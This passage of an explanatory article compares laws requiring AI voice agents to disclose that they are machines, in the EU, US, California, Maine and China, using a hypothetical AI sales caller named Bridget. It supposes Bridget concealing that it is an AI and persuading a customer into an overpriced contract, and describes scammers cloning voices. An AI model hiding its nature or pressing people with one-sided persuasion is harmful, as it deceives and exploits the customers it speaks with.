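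In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under a 1991 law on robocalls. Companies generally need consent before calling someone with such a voice. By leaving her number, the woman may have consented to a call about her complaint, but not necessarily to a sales pitch. The rule does not apply if she calls the company herself.

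The robocall rules require Bridget to name the business responsible for the call, but not to say that she is a machine. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI. Since January 2025, California has required callers who send prerecorded messages with automatic dialling equipment to say if the voice is AI-generated. A live conversation with Bridget doesn't fit the description of a prerecorded message well.

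The FCC's ruling also became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the agency's reading of the robocall law. A judge hearing a customer's lawsuit could therefore decide independently whether an AI voice counts as "artificial." Many judges would probably agree with the FCC that it does, because the word fits such voices so naturally.

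Maine's 2025 law on chatbots used in trade fits the example better. It covers both spoken and written conversation, and requires a clear notice if a reasonable consumer might otherwise think the chatbot was human.

### Audible labels and companion apps in China

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require both hidden marks and labels that people can perceive. For audio, the perceptible label can be a spoken notice or a rhythmic signal at the start, the end or a suitable point in between. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners know Morse code, so most would have to learn what the signal means, as they would with a European earcon.

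The Cyberspace Administration of China published separate draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The rules would require companies to tell users prominently that they are talking to an AI, and to remind them when they first use the service, log in again or show signs of dependence. The service would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft covers services that simulate a personality and engage users emotionally. An AI companion plainly fits that description, but a broadband company's complaints line probably doesn't, even if its AI sounds warm.

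### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must act | When | What the woman would hear from Bridget | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, conversation | Provider | At the start, when asked, and again in riskier settings | A statement that Bridget is an AI | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, marking | Provider | When the system produces the audio | Nothing without detection software | Same as above |
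| EU, deepfakes | Deployer | At first exposure, with reminders where appropriate | A spoken label, if Bridget counts as a deepfake | Same as above |
| California, bots | Person using the bot | No schedule | Nothing, because the law covers online accounts | Action under general consumer law |
| California, companions | Operator | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Nothing, because customer service is excluded | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
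| FCC | Caller | Consent before the call, company name at the start | The company's name, but not that Bridget is an AI | FCC penalties, or private lawsuits for $500 to $1,500 per call |
| China, labelling | Service provider | Start, end or middle of the audio | A spoken notice or rhythm, if the rules cover the call | Penalties under existing laws |

The European rule on conversation fits this call most clearly because it applies regardless of what the company intended or who placed the call. It also requires disclosure at the start, which probably matters, because in the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, disclosure reduced purchases less when it came late in the call.

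### A company that persuades too well

Suppose Bridget now opens with "I'm an AI assistant calling for your broadband company". The woman can hang up, ask for a person or listen more sceptically. If she stays on the line, the company has met its main duty, and Bridget can make any true argument for the expensive contract.

Experiments on labels give little reason to expect that a label would make those arguments much less persuasive. Warnings about the machine's purpose have worked better in some experiments, but none of these laws would make Bridget say, "I have instructions to sell you a longer contract." Naming the company comes closest to such a warning, since the woman can guess what a broadband company wants, but she may find it harder to guess why a companion app keeps mentioning a paid upgrade.

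More reminders would not necessarily help. The European Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", the tendency to stop noticing a message that appears everywhere. Someone who hears the same AI disclosure from their bank, dentist and electricity supplier may soon notice it no more than a recording about call quality.

Identifying a system as an AI does not excuse what it says afterwards. If an AI sales agent lies about a price, that breaks European consumer law whether or not the agent has identified itself as an AI. The AI Act separately bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A skilful but truthful sales pitch for an overpriced contract would be hard to bring under that ban, so a good deal of unwelcome persuasion remains legal.

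The code acknowledges that labels show whether content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. Labels therefore can't produce the selective distrust that the protection argument requires.

### A fraudster who ignores the rules

If a scammer clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom from her mother, the AI Act technically requires him to tell the mother that the voice is AI-generated. The Act exempts purely personal use, but the guidelines treat activity that regularly brings economic gain as professional. But someone already prepared to commit crimes such as fraud and extortion is unlikely to comply for fear of a labelling fine.

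The duties on providers are more likely to affect a scammer, because they apply to the tools he uses. A complete voice agent from a law-abiding provider should say that it is a machine, whoever is using it, and the speech it generates should contain a watermark. Article 50 also covers free and open-source systems, but someone who can alter the code can remove the announcement. A service that only turns typed words into speech doesn't converse with the victim, so it has to add only the watermark.

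If a fraudster uses an AI to pose as a bank's automated line, truthfully disclosing the AI may even make the false claim to be the bank more believable.

### Enforcement

In the best-known American case, voters in New Hampshire received calls in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the calls. That September, the FCC fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for failing to disclose an AI voice. The calls also predated the agency's ruling on AI voices. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million over its part in the false caller information. A jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

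The penalty against Lingo may be the more useful precedent. A telephone company has a known address and a business to protect, and it can check where a call comes from without judging whether the voice sounds human.

Regulators seem to have issued no fines under Article 50 in its first four months, and there is little sign that California has used its bot law. Under the European Union's amended act, the AI Office, part of the Commission, can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. With some exceptions, it supervises systems developed by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they are built on, while national authorities supervise most others. Small firms face the lower of the two limits on fines, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €60,000.

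Anyone can complain to the authorities, but customers must first know that something was wrong. If Bridget never discloses being a machine and sounds completely human, the woman will think she spoke to a helpful employee. A more convincing voice therefore makes a victim less likely to report the missing disclosure. The hidden watermark could be useful here after all, because an inspector with a recording of the call could check for it, even though the woman couldn't hear it.
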